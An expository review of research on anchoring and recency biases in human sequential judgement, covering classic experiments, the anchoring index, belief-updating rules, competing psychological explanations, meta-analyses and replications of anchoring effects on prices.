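# Anchoring and recency biases in sequential decisions: evidence from experiments and from field behaviour

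## What anchoring and recency are and how they are measured

Anchoring is the tendency for an estimate to shift toward an earlier number. Recency bias is the tendency to give the latest information more weight than it deserves. Psychologists study both mostly with short laboratory tasks, while economists and finance researchers look for them in house prices, earnings forecasts and investors' trades. The two biases can occur together in sequential decisions, where a person starts with an earlier figure and then receives new information.

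### The wheel of fortune and the anchoring index

The best-known demonstration of anchoring is in Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). They spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants to get a number between 0 and 100, asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then asked for an estimate of the percentage. The median estimate was 25 per cent in the group that got 10 and 45 per cent in the group that got 65. The spin carried no information about the United Nations, so the two groups should have given about the same answer. Paying participants for accuracy did not shrink the gap. Later researchers found anchoring with many other questions, although *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a statistical summary of some 2,600 results, points to weaker effects, or none, for random numbers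 like these.

An anchor is a number that a person encounters before making a judgement and that may shift the judgement towards it. Psychologists measure this shift with the anchoring index, which is the difference between the estimates after a high and a low anchor, divided by the difference between the anchors. For the wheel, the index is (45 − 25) / (65 − 10), or about 0.36. The index is 0 if people ignore the anchor and 1 if they simply repeat it.

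Comparing the index across questions makes sense only if the anchors are about equally extreme in each. In *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*, Jacowitz and Kahneman (1995) therefore first put their questions to a calibration group that saw no anchors. They set the low anchor at the 15th percentile of that group's answers and the high anchor at the 85th, so that questions in different units, such as miles and years, had comparable anchors.

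If one group sees no anchor, researchers can also calculate a separate index for each anchor. The index is the shift from the unanchored median to the anchored one, as a share of the distance from the unanchored median to the anchor. It depends on a sound unanchored median. *Cognitive Biases of Consumers’ Risk Perception of Foodborne Diseases in China* reports a survey in which people struggled to guess how common such diseases were without a hint, and the researchers used an official figure in place of the missing median. An index built that way mixes the anchor's effect with any error people would have made without it.

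The index measures how strongly a question's anchor affects a group, and it is a poor measure of how susceptible each person is. *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable* (Röseler, Weber and colleagues, 2024) pooled 41 studies, with almost 10,000 participants, in which each person answered several anchored questions. The average correlation between a person's scores on different questions was about 0.13, and the usual minimum for a reliable test is 0.3. Some researchers get more consistent scores by asking for an estimate both before and after the anchor, but Röseler and colleagues object that the person's first answer then acts as a second anchor.

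### One rule for updating a belief

The same arithmetic extends to numbers that arrive one after another. Suppose a person holds a belief about some quantity and then meets a new item of evidence. A simple rule for the next belief is:

new belief = old belief + w × (new item − old belief)

The weight w measures how far a person moves from the old belief toward the new item, as a share of the gap between them. At w = 0 the person ignores the item, and at w = 1 the person adopts it and drops everything earlier. Wilson, Nassar and Gold (2013), in *A Mixture of Delta-Rules Approximation to Bayesian Inference in Change-Point Problems*, call this way of updating the delta rule and treat w as a learning rate. The belief-adjustment model, discussed later with order effects, is closely related.

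The wheel experiment fits the rule if one treats the anchor as the old belief and the estimate a person would have made without it as the new item. The anchoring index is then 1 − w. An index of 0.36 means that people moved about 0.64 of the way from the anchor to their unanchored estimate, and both medians are consistent with an unanchored estimate of about 34 per cent. The rule describes only how strongly the anchor pulled on estimates. It doesn't explain the mental process, and nobody actually believed the number on the wheel.

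Choplin and Tawney (2010), in *Mathematically Modeling Anchoring Effects*, fitted an equivalent formula to estimates of the Sears Tower's height from 160 passengers on Chicago's elevated trains. Each passenger first marked the tower's height on a drawing, between the outlines of two other skyscrapers, which recorded their initial belief without making them name a number. Half the passengers then compared the tower with an anchor of 1,367 feet, and everyone gave an estimate in feet. The best-fitting weight on the anchor was 0.47, so w was 0.53. Estimates were on average 480 feet from the anchor among passengers who had not seen it and 128 feet among those who had. Some of that difference may be learning, since a person with little idea how tall skyscrapers are in feet can pick up the scale from the question.

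The rule's effect over a whole sequence depends on how w changes from item to item. If w is 1/k at the k-th item (1 for the first, 1/2 for the second, 1/3 for the third), the belief is always the plain average of the items so far. After a 4 and a 10, for example, it is 4 + 1/2 × (10 − 4) = 7.

If w is constant instead, every new item takes the same share of the belief and shrinks the share of all the earlier ones. Later items therefore get more weight than earlier ones, which is a recency effect. If w falls faster than 1/k, say as 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16, late items barely change the belief. Earlier items then get more weight than later ones, which is a primacy effect. Two neighbouring items get equal weight if 1/w rises by exactly one between them. A smaller rise gives more weight to the later item, and a larger rise gives more to the earlier one.

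Suppose an investor initially believes that a fund will return 0 per cent a year, and uses w = 0.5 throughout. Yearly returns of 10, 10, 10 and −10 per cent, which average 5, move the belief to 5, 7.5, 8.75 and finally about −0.6. If the −10 comes first, the average is the same, but the belief moves to −5, 2.5, 6.25 and finally about 8.1.

| Weight on the k-th return | Final belief after 10, 10, 10, −10 | Final belief after −10, 10, 10, 10 |
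|---|---|---|
| 1/k (plain average) | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 every time (recency) | −0.6 | 8.1 |
| 1/k² (primacy) | 8.75 | −2.5 |

If all four years are equally informative, the fourth return should get a weight of 1/4. The investor who uses 1/2 gives one bad year as much weight as the three good years combined, which is recency. An investor who uses 1/16 hardly reacts to the bad year and stays close to the earlier figure, which is anchoring. Anchoring therefore means setting the weight w too low, and recency means setting it too high.

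This is also why one person can show both biases: the right weight differs from task to task, and the weight people use need not change with it. In the wheel experiment the right w was 1, because the starting number was worthless. Someone who closed 0.6 of the gap there and 0.6 of the gap at the fourth return would look anchored in the first task and prone to recency in the second without having changed habits. Both biases can even appear within one sequence. If the investor's starting belief of 0 was only a placeholder, then 5 was too weak a response to the first return of 10, and −0.6 was too strong a response to the last one.

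A weight between 0 and 1 puts the judgement between the earlier figure and the new item. Psychologists use the term assimilation for movement towards an earlier item or number, and Chapman and Johnson (2000), in *Incorporating the Irrelevant*, define anchoring as a case of it. In a contrast effect, people instead judge an item lower because the one before it was high, or higher because it was low, as when a teacher marks down an average essay after reading a brilliant one. This corresponds to a w above 1 in the rule, which puts the judgement beyond the new item, on the side away from the old one.

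### When order should matter

Judging whether a weight is too large or too small requires a standard, usually Bayes' rule, the formula in probability theory for revising a belief on new evidence. Under this rule, each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by some factor, and the order of multiplication does not change the result. *Commutativity of probabilistic belief revision* (Jacobs, 2025) explains this property and contrasts it with human judgement, which is very sensitive to order. If the items are equally informative and the situation is stable, their order should make no difference to the final belief, and any difference it does make is an order effect.

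Researchers can measure recency and primacy without knowing the right answer by presenting the same evidence in two orders and comparing the judgments. Tversky and Kahneman (1974) gave high school students five seconds to estimate a product. The median estimate was 2,250 among students who saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 and 512 among those who saw the same numbers in ascending order. The correct answer is 40,320. The students apparently multiplied the first few numbers and adjusted too little from there, so the result shows both anchoring on a self-generated number and a primacy effect.

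In research on how people learn causes, the common design shows participants a cause that makes an effect more likely in one half of the study and less likely in the other, so that its average influence is zero. A final judgement that leans towards the first half indicates primacy, and one that leans towards the second half indicates recency. Rottman and Zhang (2025), in *Learning about causal relations that change over time*, note that such studies have found both effects and that they are usually slight.

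Ashinoff, Buck and colleagues (2022), in *The effects of base rate neglect on sequential belief updating*, had a computer pick one of two boxes, one with mostly blue beads and the other with mostly green, and show participants eight beads from it one at a time. After each bead, participants stated the probability that the computer had picked the blue or the green box. The sequences came in mirror-image pairs, with the informative beads early in one and late in the other, and the gap between the two final answers measured recency. An ideal observer would give the same final answer to both. The 151 participants in the first study gave higher probabilities to the correct box when the informative beads came late.

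Evidence about a probability adds up instead of averaging out, so the rule takes a different form. On the scale of log-odds (the logarithm of the odds), the correct new belief is the old belief plus the evidence in the new bead. Recency appears when people count the old belief at less than its full value. If they count it at 0.88 of its value, a figure Ashinoff and colleagues used in a simulation, the first of eight beads has about 41 per cent as much influence as the last.

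All of this assumes a stable situation, but many situations change. Wilson and colleagues give the example of a share whose price scatters around 10 dollars until, perhaps after a court case, it starts to scatter around 20. A trader with a constant w of 0.2 predicts well before the change and badly after it. Five days later, the prediction has on average moved only two thirds of the way from 10 to 20 dollars. A trader with a high w catches up at once but overreacts to random fluctuations while the price is stable. The best policy is to lower the weight while nothing changes and raise it sharply when something does. Heavy weight on the latest items is therefore correct after a real change, when averaging the whole record would be a mistake.

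People seem to adjust how much weight they give new information to suit the situation, but not far enough. In *Demand Forecasting Behavior*, Kremer, Moritz and Siemsen (2011) had participants forecast series with different amounts of temporary noise and lasting change. Forecasters overreacted to their latest error when the series was relatively stable and underreacted when it was unstable, and the overreaction hurt their performance more. *Detecting Regime Shifts*, which reports three experiments on spotting a change, offers an explanation called system neglect, in which people react mainly to the signals they see and only secondarily to the kind of system that produced them. Such a person would show recency in a calm market and something much like anchoring in a turbulent one.

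### When the earlier figure carries information

The wheel was a clean test because its number carried no information about the answer. Most of the earlier figures that people meet at work do carry some. An anchor that provides real evidence about the quantity being estimated is called informative, and some influence from it is proper. Chapman and Johnson use the example of valuing an inherited antique chair. It is sensible to start from a dealer's price for a very similar chair and adjust for the difference in condition, but not to start from the price of a chair signed by its designer and ignore the signature.

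Chapman and Johnson concentrate on uninformative anchors because influence from a number that people themselves regard as irrelevant is clearly a bias. Even in a laboratory, participants may take a number as a hint, reasoning that the experimenter would not mention it without a purpose. Experimenters can avoid this by using a number that nobody could take for a hint. In one test, participants estimated the year of Attila the Hun's defeat in Europe after considering a figure built from their own phone numbers.

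Outside the laboratory, an earlier figure's influence on a judgement is a bias only if it is larger than the information in that figure justifies. Suppose a buyer judges from neighbouring sales that a house is worth 300,000 dollars and then sees an asking price of 340,000. If asking prices in that town predict sale prices as accurately as buyers' own estimates do, and the errors of the two are unrelated, the best estimate is halfway between them, at 320,000. A buyer who settles on 320,000 has moved half the distance to the anchor, more than the 0.36 in the wheel experiment, but has made no mistake. Only a shift beyond 320,000 would be anchoring bias.

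House sale records contain asking prices and sale prices, but not what buyers would have thought a house was worth had they never seen the asking price. They also leave out some of what the seller knew. An owner who has just replaced the roof can ask for more, and the house can sell for more, without anyone being biased. To measure anchoring, a researcher has to estimate how well the earlier figure predicts the outcome and compare that with the weight people give it, or find cases where the figure changed for reasons unrelated to value. Recency raises the same problem. Investors who follow last year's returns are wrong only to the extent that they overestimate how much returns persist.

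A vignette experiment, in which people judge a written, hypothetical case, avoids much of this difficulty. The researcher can give a hundred judges the same invented burglary, change one number in half of the copies, and attribute any difference in the sentences to that number. But the sentences have no real consequences, the file is two pages long, and the judge has no colleagues to consult and no appeal court to consider. Even here, if the number is the prosecutor's demand, a judge may reasonably treat this anchor as information about the case.

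Field evidence comes from decisions people make in ordinary life or work. The stakes are real, and the anchors are usually informative. Some field evidence is still experimental. For example, a charity can vary the anchor by randomly assigning households to receive letters with different suggested gifts, and the donors decide with their own money.

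## Why a starting number pulls an estimate

Psychologists have proposed several reasons why people move only part of the way from an anchor to their own estimate. All of them can explain the wheel-of-fortune result, but they predict different effects when people get more time, more money or a different kind of number. Experiments that vary these conditions can therefore distinguish between them.

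### Adjustment that stops too soon

Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people start at the anchor and adjust away from it, but not far enough. Nicholas Epley and Thomas Gilovich later described this adjustment as a series of steps. A person asks whether the anchor is a plausible answer. If it isn't, the person moves some distance and asks again, stopping at the first value that seems plausible. Someone guessing the freezing point of vodka may start from 0°C, because water freezes there, and work downwards. If anything between −20°C and −40°C seems plausible, this person stops near −20°C. Someone with the same beliefs about vodka who started from −100°C would stop near −40°C, because the anchor determines which edge of the plausible range a person reaches first.

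Time limits and distraction should therefore strengthen anchoring by cutting adjustment short, and rewards for accuracy should weaken it by prolonging adjustment. For years, results only partly matched these predictions. According to the review in Lieder (2017), *The anchoring bias reflects rational use of cognitive resources*, money and warnings reduced the pull of anchors that people had generated themselves, like the 0°C above, but mostly failed when the experimenter supplied the number. Epley and Gilovich concluded that people adjust only from their own anchors and that supplied ones work in some other way. Then Simmons, LeBoeuf and Nelson (2010) found that motivation to be accurate increased adjustment from both kinds, provided people knew whether the answer lay above or below the anchor. Without that knowledge, extra adjustment can just as easily go in the wrong direction.

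### Memories that fit the anchor

Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack proposed a different process for supplied anchors, which they called selective accessibility. Suppose someone has to say whether the Eiffel Tower is taller or shorter than 800 metres. The person considers whether it could be 800 metres tall and searches memory for facts that would fit, such as that it is much taller than the buildings around it. Those facts are still easy to recall when the person then estimates the height, so they push the estimate up.

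If this explanation is right, the effect should be specific to the quantity in the comparison. Strack and Mussweiler found that an anchor for the height of the Brandenburg Gate affected estimates of its height much more than estimates of its width. The effect should also persist after a delay, and Mussweiler found anchoring a week after the comparison.

Other evidence counts against selective accessibility. The theory says that anchoring starts with a comparison, but Wilson, Houston and colleagues (1996), in *A New Look at Anchoring Effects*, found anchoring from uninformative numbers that participants never had to compare with the target. Paying enough attention to the number was sufficient. Harris and colleagues (2019) tried to repeat one of the theory's central experiments and did not reproduce the key result, as they report in *Failures to replicate a key result of the selective accessibility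 theory of anchoring*. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025), in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, regard selective accessibility as refuted.

### A distorted scale

Shane Frederick and Daniel Mochon attribute the effect to the response scale. A person may have a stable idea of how heavy a giraffe is but still has to express it in pounds. Someone who has just thought about 15 pounds finds that 1,000 pounds feels enormous, and so picks a smaller number for the same giraffe. On this view, it hardly matters which object the anchor was compared with. Mochon and Frederick found that an anchor shifted estimates of a camera's price about equally whether people had first compared the anchor with the price of a camera or of a GPS device, which is hard for selective accessibility to explain.

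The distortion should also be brief, because the next number on the same scale would distort the scale again. Bahník (2021), in *Anchoring without scale distortion*, tested this with 512 people in Prague. A simulated slot machine gave each person a random number from 1 to 1,000, and the person said whether some object was larger or smaller than that many metres. Each person made thirteen of these comparisons, about objects such as the Eiffel Tower and a football field. Participants then estimated all thirteen sizes in the same order, so twelve other questions about metres came between each anchor and its estimate.

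The original anchors still had a strong effect. Estimates were about 234 metres higher for an anchor of 1,000 than for an anchor of 1, an anchoring index of roughly 0.23. A person's estimate for the previous object had much less influence. When that estimate was 1,000 metres higher, the next was about 35 metres higher, and even that may only reflect people's habit of giving similar numbers in a row.

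Defenders of scale distortion could reply that participants remembered their anchors, or had already settled on an estimate during the comparison. Bahník concedes both possibilities, but the second fits badly with the camera result, since a person who has compared only the GPS device has not yet thought about the camera. Distortion may still explain why one answer slightly influences the next answer about an unrelated object, which other theories have trouble explaining.

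### Uncertainty, caution and hints

An anchor has little effect on a person who knows the answer precisely. In *Noise Increases Anchoring Effects*, Lee and Morewedge (2022) developed this idea into a theory that separates bias towards an anchor from noise in a person's judgement. Noise here means uncertainty about the right value, which widens the range of answers that seem plausible. It increases with the size of a perceived quantity, so it's easier to tell 10 dots from 15 than 210 from 215. Anchoring should therefore be stronger when people judge larger quantities, even if the anchor is equally irrelevant at every size.

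Lee and Morewedge found this pattern in 11 preregistered experiments (with plans published before data collection), in which 3,552 adults counted dots or set the most they would pay for things such as hotels and doughnuts. Comparisons of relevant and irrelevant anchors showed that noise amplified an existing bias but produced no anchoring on its own. Noise therefore helps predict when anchoring will be large, but it doesn't explain the bias itself.

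People may stay close to a starting number partly because they are cautious about extreme answers. In *Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring*, Lewis, Gaertig and Simmons (2018) proposed that an anchor makes distant estimates feel extreme, so people avoid them. They tested this by changing how extreme a given adjustment felt. In one study, 1,165 participants predicted the total points in basketball games after seeing an expert's prediction, such as 206. Each could move away from it by at most 6 points plus the last digit of their own phone number. Of those limited to 6 points, 44 per cent moved the full 6, while of those allowed 15, 57 per cent moved 6 or more.

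A phone number has no bearing on basketball, so the range of plausible scores was the same for everyone, and the limit should not affect a person who stops at the first plausible score. The accuracy bonus even gave people a reason to choose the limit, because that answer would win if the score landed there or anywhere beyond it. The effect remained in a further study where all participants saw the same row of numbers and only the available buttons differed, so the ends of the scale could not have acted as new anchors.

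These experiments show that people can adjust less from an anchor because a larger adjustment feels extreme. They don't show how much of ordinary anchoring this explains, because most anchoring tasks have no limit, and the anchor here was an expert's prediction, which participants had good reason to stay near.

The simplest explanation is that people take the anchor as a hint about the right answer. Experimenters try to rule this out by using random numbers as anchors. *The Effect of Depth of Processing and Delay on the Anchoring Effect* describes a related view, borrowed from research on persuasion, in which people may accept the hint with little thought or think it through and recall facts that support it.

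Bahník's participants watched the slot machine spin, yet their estimates still moved toward the number it produced. An obviously random number gives no hint about the answer, so hints cannot fully explain the effect. However, random numbers had weaker effects across the results in *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, which suggests that hints contribute something when a number could be meaningful.

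### When stopping early is the best policy

Adjusting too little can be reasonable rather than lazy, because thinking takes time that has other uses. Lieder's paper presents a model in which a person adjusts an estimate until further improvement is no longer worth the time.

The model starts with the person's own beliefs, which make some answers more plausible than others. The first guess is the anchor. At each step the person considers a small random change. If the new value is more plausible than the current one, the person adopts it. If it is only half as plausible, the person adopts it half the time. After many steps the guess no longer depends on where it started, but after a few it still does. On average each step removes a roughly constant share of the remaining distance. If r is the share that survives one step, then after t steps:

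average estimate ≈ rᵗ × anchor + (1 − rᵗ) × own belief

This is again the rule for updating a belief, with w = 1 − rᵗ, so the anchoring index is rᵗ. The person chooses the t that minimizes the total loss from expected error and time spent.

Suppose a participant in the wheel of fortune experiment would have said 34 per cent without an anchor and starts from 65. Each step removes 40 per cent of the remaining distance (so r = 0.6). The penalty is 1 unit for each percentage point of error and 5 units of time for each step.

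| Steps | Estimate | Distance from own belief | Time cost | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65.0 | 31.0 | 0 | 31.0 |
| 1 | 52.6 | 18.6 | 5 | 23.6 |
| 2 | 45.2 | 11.2 | 10 | 21.2 |
| 3 | 40.7 | 6.7 | 15 | 21.7 |
| 4 | 38.0 | 4.0 | 20 | 24.0 |

The third step would bring the estimate 4.5 points closer, but the time it takes counts for 5 units, so the best policy is to stop after two steps, at about 45. From the anchor of 10, two steps are again best and lead to about 25. These are the medians that Tversky and Kahneman reported. The match is not evidence for the model, because the share of 40 per cent was chosen to produce it. The model does predict how the estimate from the higher anchor would change under other conditions. If errors count twice as much, the person should take four steps and answer 38. If time counts twice as much, the person should take one step and answer 52.6.

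The example ignores the fact that people don't know in advance how far the anchor is from their own belief. In the model, they set the number of steps to suit the problems they usually face. The model also differs from Epley and Gilovich's version in that people adjust from anchors they are given as well as ones they generate themselves, and may take some steps in the wrong direction.

Lieder, Griffiths and Huys (2017), in *Empirical evidence for resource-rational anchoring and adjustment*, tested the prediction by having people guess when a commuter's bus would leave, after seeing its timetable and ten previous departures. In some rounds participants lost points for every second they took, and in some for every minute of error. Their guesses seemed to start from a delay of about 7.5 minutes. They moved 50.7 per cent of the way from there to the actual delay when there was no time penalty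 and 31.0 per cent when there was one. A penalty for error raised the figure from 31.6 to 50.1 per cent.

The analysis of this experiment included only 24 people, and the starting point was inferred from their answers. A second experiment with supplied anchors gave the same pattern. The bus delays were also partly random, so even the best possible guesses would have covered only part of the distance from the starting point to the actual delay. The differences between conditions are therefore more informative than the percentages.

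### Experiments on time, distraction and payment

Any account of step-by-step adjustment seems to imply that people anchor more when they have less time. Röseler and colleagues tested this with ordinary anchoring questions in four preregistered studies with 898 participants in total.

In the first study, 180 people estimated the lengths of rivers after hints that the true length was above or below a given figure. Half had about two minutes to finish a list that took the others a median of 266 seconds. Estimates after high anchors exceeded those after low anchors by 1,629 kilometres under the time limit and by 1,507 kilometres without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the last study, 368 people answered three of Jacowitz and Kahneman's questions, such as the height of the tallest redwood. Those under time pressure took 4.2 seconds on average to answer, and the others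 took 9.9 seconds. Anchoring was strong in both groups and no stronger under time pressure.

The two studies in between are harder to use because neither found reliable anchoring that time pressure could strengthen. In one, 290 people had between 4 and 22 seconds to mark the distance between two cities on a line, and their answers moved away from the anchor, a contrast effect. In the other, 60 people chose between two counts of a letter in a grid, and the anchor made no reliable difference. The evidence on time pressure therefore comes mainly from the river and redwood studies. Across all four studies, the correlation between time pressure and anchoring was 0.02, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09.

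Röseler and colleagues reject the idea that people move steadily away from an anchor until they are cut off. They still favour some form of adjustment, probably one in which people go back and forth. A defender of the older version could argue that hurried people take the same steps faster, or that all the steps fit into a second or two, and the data don't strictly rule out either explanation. The implications for Lieder's model are less clear. It allows for steps in both directions, but it too predicts more bias when people have less time. The bus experiments support this prediction, but the river and redwood studies do not. Röseler and colleagues doubt that tasks like the bus experiments measure anchoring at all, because they differ so much from the usual ones.

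Epley and Gilovich reported that adjustment depends on a person's taste for effortful thinking (need for cognition), on mental load and on forewarning, but replications have given this little support. Röseler (2024) reports three replications with 657 participants in which none of the three factors made a difference, whether the anchors were supplied or self-generated, though anchoring itself appeared as usual. FORRT's *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists this attempt as mixed and an earlier one on forewarning, by Kroworsch and colleagues (2021), as failed. The result for need for cognition is the least surprising, since individual anchoring scores are too unreliable to correlate much with any personality trait.

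*A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators* reports the broadest test, in which researchers varied many conditions within one preregistered project with 1,968 participants. The researchers supplied all the anchors. Mental load and more extreme anchors increased anchoring, while techniques for countering the bias and anchors that carried less information about the answer reduced it. Anchoring changed little or not at all when the researchers paid people for accuracy, told them whether the answer was above or below the anchor, made the anchor more precise or put a page break between anchor and estimate. People who felt they knew more about the subject were less anchored.

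The researchers judged that this pattern fits adjustment and noise better than selective accessibility and the persuasion view. Adjustment gets only partial support, because it predicts the effect of load but also predicts an effect of payment, particularly when people know which way to move, as in the experiments by Simmons and colleagues. The load result can't separate adjustment from noise, because load would also raise anchoring if it made people less sure of their own estimates. The result also conflicts with the replications, where load had no effect. Across the published literature, studies that paid participants tended to find smaller effects, but they also differed from the unpaid studies in other ways.

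Anchoring may not have a single explanation. *A Guide to the Literature on Anchoring* attributes it to several processes that all draw estimates towards an available number. On present evidence, people probably don't adjust in one direction and stop at the first plausible value, though they may adjust in some looser way. Selective accessibility has lost much of its support. There is good evidence that noise amplifies the effect and, from one kind of task, that extremeness aversion contributes to it. Numbers that could be informative pull estimates partly because people treat them as hints. Scale distortion probably matters only when one number closely follows another.

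### Whether more effort helps

Which of these accounts is right affects what to expect outside the laboratory. Suppose a valuer who has seen a seller's asking price gets an extra day and a bonus for accuracy. If the valuer adjusts step by step from that price and stops when more thought isn't worth the time, the extra day and the bonus should both bring the valuation closer to what the other evidence supports. If the asking price mainly brings to mind the house's good points, an extra day may only produce more of them. The remedy would then be to look deliberately for reasons why the price is wrong, which Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000) called considering the opposite.

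Effort is also the wrong remedy for caution. A valuation 80,000 below the asking price may feel just as extreme on the second day, though it might feel less so once the valuer has seen how widely asking and sale prices differ in that town. Under the noise account, the extra day helps if the valuer spends it collecting sales of similar houses, but rereading the same file does little. If the asking price is a real hint about the house's value, it should still have some influence however much effort the valuer makes.

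In the metastudy, people who felt well informed were less anchored, while payment for accuracy hardly mattered. This suggests that knowledge reduces anchoring, but the researchers measured knowledge rather than assigning it, so something else about those people may explain the difference.

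## How large anchoring is in experiments and with real money

Most experiments on why anchoring happens use questions of fact, such as the length of a river, but economists are more interested in prices. If an arbitrary number can change what people offer for a bottle of wine, their offers reveal less about how much they want it than economic theory assumes. Anchoring is large and easy to reproduce with questions of fact. Its effect on what people pay is smaller and less reliable, and researchers have argued about its size for two decades.

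### The average over fifty years

The average effect in *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* is g = 0.825 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.765 to 0.884). The analysis covers 2,601 effect sizes, of which 1,280 compare a high anchor with a low one. The effect size g is the difference between two group means in standard deviations. If the answers in both groups follow a bell curve, a g of 0.825 means the average person given the high anchor makes a higher estimate than about 80 per cent of the people given the low one.

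The narrow interval applies only to the average. Chance accounts for about 6 per cent of the variation between individual results (I² = 93.73 per cent), so the average is a poor prediction for any particular question or kind of anchor.

Journals publish striking results more readily than null results, so the average of published studies tends to be too high. Corrections for this publication bias often compare small studies with large ones. Small studies are imprecise, so they reach statistical significance only when their estimates happen to be large. If null results stay unpublished, published small studies will show larger effects than large ones, and researchers can use that gap to estimate the unbiased average. According to *50 Years of Anchoring*, an earlier version of the same analysis, the corrections reduced the average only slightly.

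Such corrections are less reliable when effects vary this much, because small studies may use different questions from large ones. Replications provide a separate check. One project repeated classic factual questions in 36 samples and found stronger anchoring than the original study (cited in Yoon, Fong and Dimoka, 2019, *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments*).

Some anchors have little or no effect, most clearly incidental anchors, which people merely happen to see. Clayton Critcher and Thomas Gilovich reported in 2008 that people expected to spend more at a restaurant named Studio 97 than at one named Studio 17. But a large replication of this line of work, described in Replication Index's *Incidental Anchoring Bites the Dust*, found an effect of only 0.04 standard deviations. In an experiment in *What Stimuli Are Necessary for Anchoring Effects to Occur?*, a number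 shifted estimates only when it appeared with a cue related in meaning to the question.

Anchors also have less effect when they measure something other than what the question asks about, such as a weight given before a question about length, or when they are random, like the number on the wheel of fortune.

### A price from a social security number

*Coherent Arbitrariness* (Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2003) extended research on anchoring to prices. The researchers showed 55 MBA students six products: a cordless trackball, a cordless keyboard, an average wine, a rare wine, a design book and a box of Belgian chocolates. Each student wrote down the last two digits of their social security number as a price in dollars and said whether they would buy each product at that price. The students then named the most they would pay for each.

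The offers were real, and the procedure gave students a reason to name their true limit. The experimenters drew a random price, and a student whose offer was higher bought the product at that price. The offer therefore affected whether the student bought, but not the price. Someone who values a wine at 20 dollars but offers 10 misses the chance to buy it for 15, and someone who offers 30 may have to pay 25.

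The students whose digits were in the bottom fifth offered a mean of 8.64 dollars for the average wine, and those in the top fifth offered 27.91. Across the products, the top fifth offered between 2.16 and 3.46 times as much as the bottom fifth. The two groups' anchors were about 80 dollars apart, so the anchoring index for the wine is roughly 19 / 80, or 0.24, which is less than the 0.36 in the wheel experiment. The ratios are large despite the lower index because the products were cheap compared with many of the anchors.

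Students offered more for the rare wine than for the average one, whatever their digits. Ariely and colleagues called this combination coherent arbitrariness, because the level of a person's offers depends on an arbitrary anchor but the differences between them make sense. An economist who saw only the offers would think they came from stable preferences.

In another experiment, people said how much they wanted to be paid to listen to an unpleasant sound for 10, 30 or 60 seconds. They first considered a payment of 10 cents, 50 cents or nothing, and the higher anchor raised their prices. Anchoring also appeared in an auction where the three lowest bidders had to listen to the sound and were each paid the fourth-lowest bid.

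### Replications that disagreed

Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012), in *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments*, repeated the product experiment in a laboratory and found much less anchoring. (WTP is willingness to pay, and WTA is willingness to accept, the lowest price at which a person would sell.) The 78 buyers were undergraduates who each generated random prices on a computer. The correlations between these prices and the students' offers were close to zero. For the four products most like the original ones, students with anchors in the top fifth offered slightly less than those with anchors in the bottom fifth.

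Anchors did not affect how people valued simple lotteries, but they moved selling prices for ordinary goods slightly in the expected direction. Fudenberg and colleagues concluded from this that anchoring is real but small (quoted in Collins, 2016, *Replicating anchoring effects*). A Swedish replication with 116 students came closer to the original result, finding anchoring for five of six products.

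Maniadis, Tufano and List (2013), in *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer*, repeated the experiment with unpleasant sounds. The high anchor raised the prices people asked by 28.57 per cent, about half the original effect. A difference at least this large would appear about a quarter of the time if the anchor had no effect (p = 0.253). They used the result to argue for caution about first findings in general. In their model, the chance that a significant finding is true depends on how plausible the idea was beforehand, how likely the study was to detect a real effect and how many teams were looking for one.

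Suppose researchers test 100 ideas, of which 10 are true, and their studies detect a true effect half the time and report an effect 5 per cent of the time when there is none. They will get about 5 true findings and 4.5 false ones, so about 53 per cent of their findings are true. If five teams test each idea and one significant result is enough for publication, that share falls to about a third. If instead a single team's finding holds up in one independent repeat of the same quality, the chance that it is true rises to about 92 per cent.

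The psychologists Uri Simonsohn, Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson (2013), in *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review*, a post on their blog Data Colada, replied that the sound experiment was not a failed replication, because its estimate was too imprecise to distinguish no effect from a large one. Nearly half the prices were 10 cents or less, so a low anchor could hardly push them down, and rounding could hide a rise. For example, a person whose price doubled from 3 to 6 cents might say 5 cents both times. The length of the sound also affected prices less than in the original experiment, and relative to that effect, anchoring was about as strong as in the original.

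They also checked whether the original researchers might have published only their lucky results. When an effect does not exist, significant p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 0.05, while a real effect produces mostly very small ones. Four of the five original studies had p-values below 0.01 and the fifth was below 0.02, which makes a false positive very unlikely.

The reply supports the existence of the effect more strongly than its original size. The sound replication found an effect of 0.26 standard deviations, with an upper limit of 0.64, compared with an original estimate of 0.94. Measured as a percentage difference in prices, however, the replication is compatible with an effect larger than the original.

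Yoon and colleagues tested whether differences in procedure could explain the conflicting results for products. In their first study, they recruited 116 undergraduates either in class or by email, and took the anchors either from the students' social security numbers or from a deck of cards numbered 0 to 99. Neither the recruitment method nor the source of the anchor made a detectable difference. Offers rose by an average of 19 cents for each extra dollar in the anchor. In a second study, they presented the task to 82 students either as a lesson in estimating demand or as an experiment. This made no difference either, and offers rose by about 23 cents per dollar.

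In a third study, each of 216 students drew a separate random price for every product, and some first recalled what they had paid for similar things. Anchoring was no weaker, at 26 cents per dollar. The anchoring index also measures how much an answer changes per unit of change in the anchor, so these results are equivalent to indices of 0.19 to 0.26, close to the 0.24 for Ariely's wine. Yoon and colleagues also pooled 30 product results from five studies, some their own and some earlier, and found an average correlation of 0.27 between anchor and offer. The laboratory experiment by Fudenberg and colleagues differed from the others by more than chance would explain, and none of the procedural differences explained the gap.

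### Numbers that people know to be random

Ioannidis, Offerman and Sloof (2020), in *On the effect of anchoring on valuations*, proposed that people adjust their prices only to numbers that might be informative. The digits of a social security number are unrelated to the value of wine, but participants may think otherwise. In one of Chapman and Johnson's experiments, 34 per cent of participants thought the anchor was informative.

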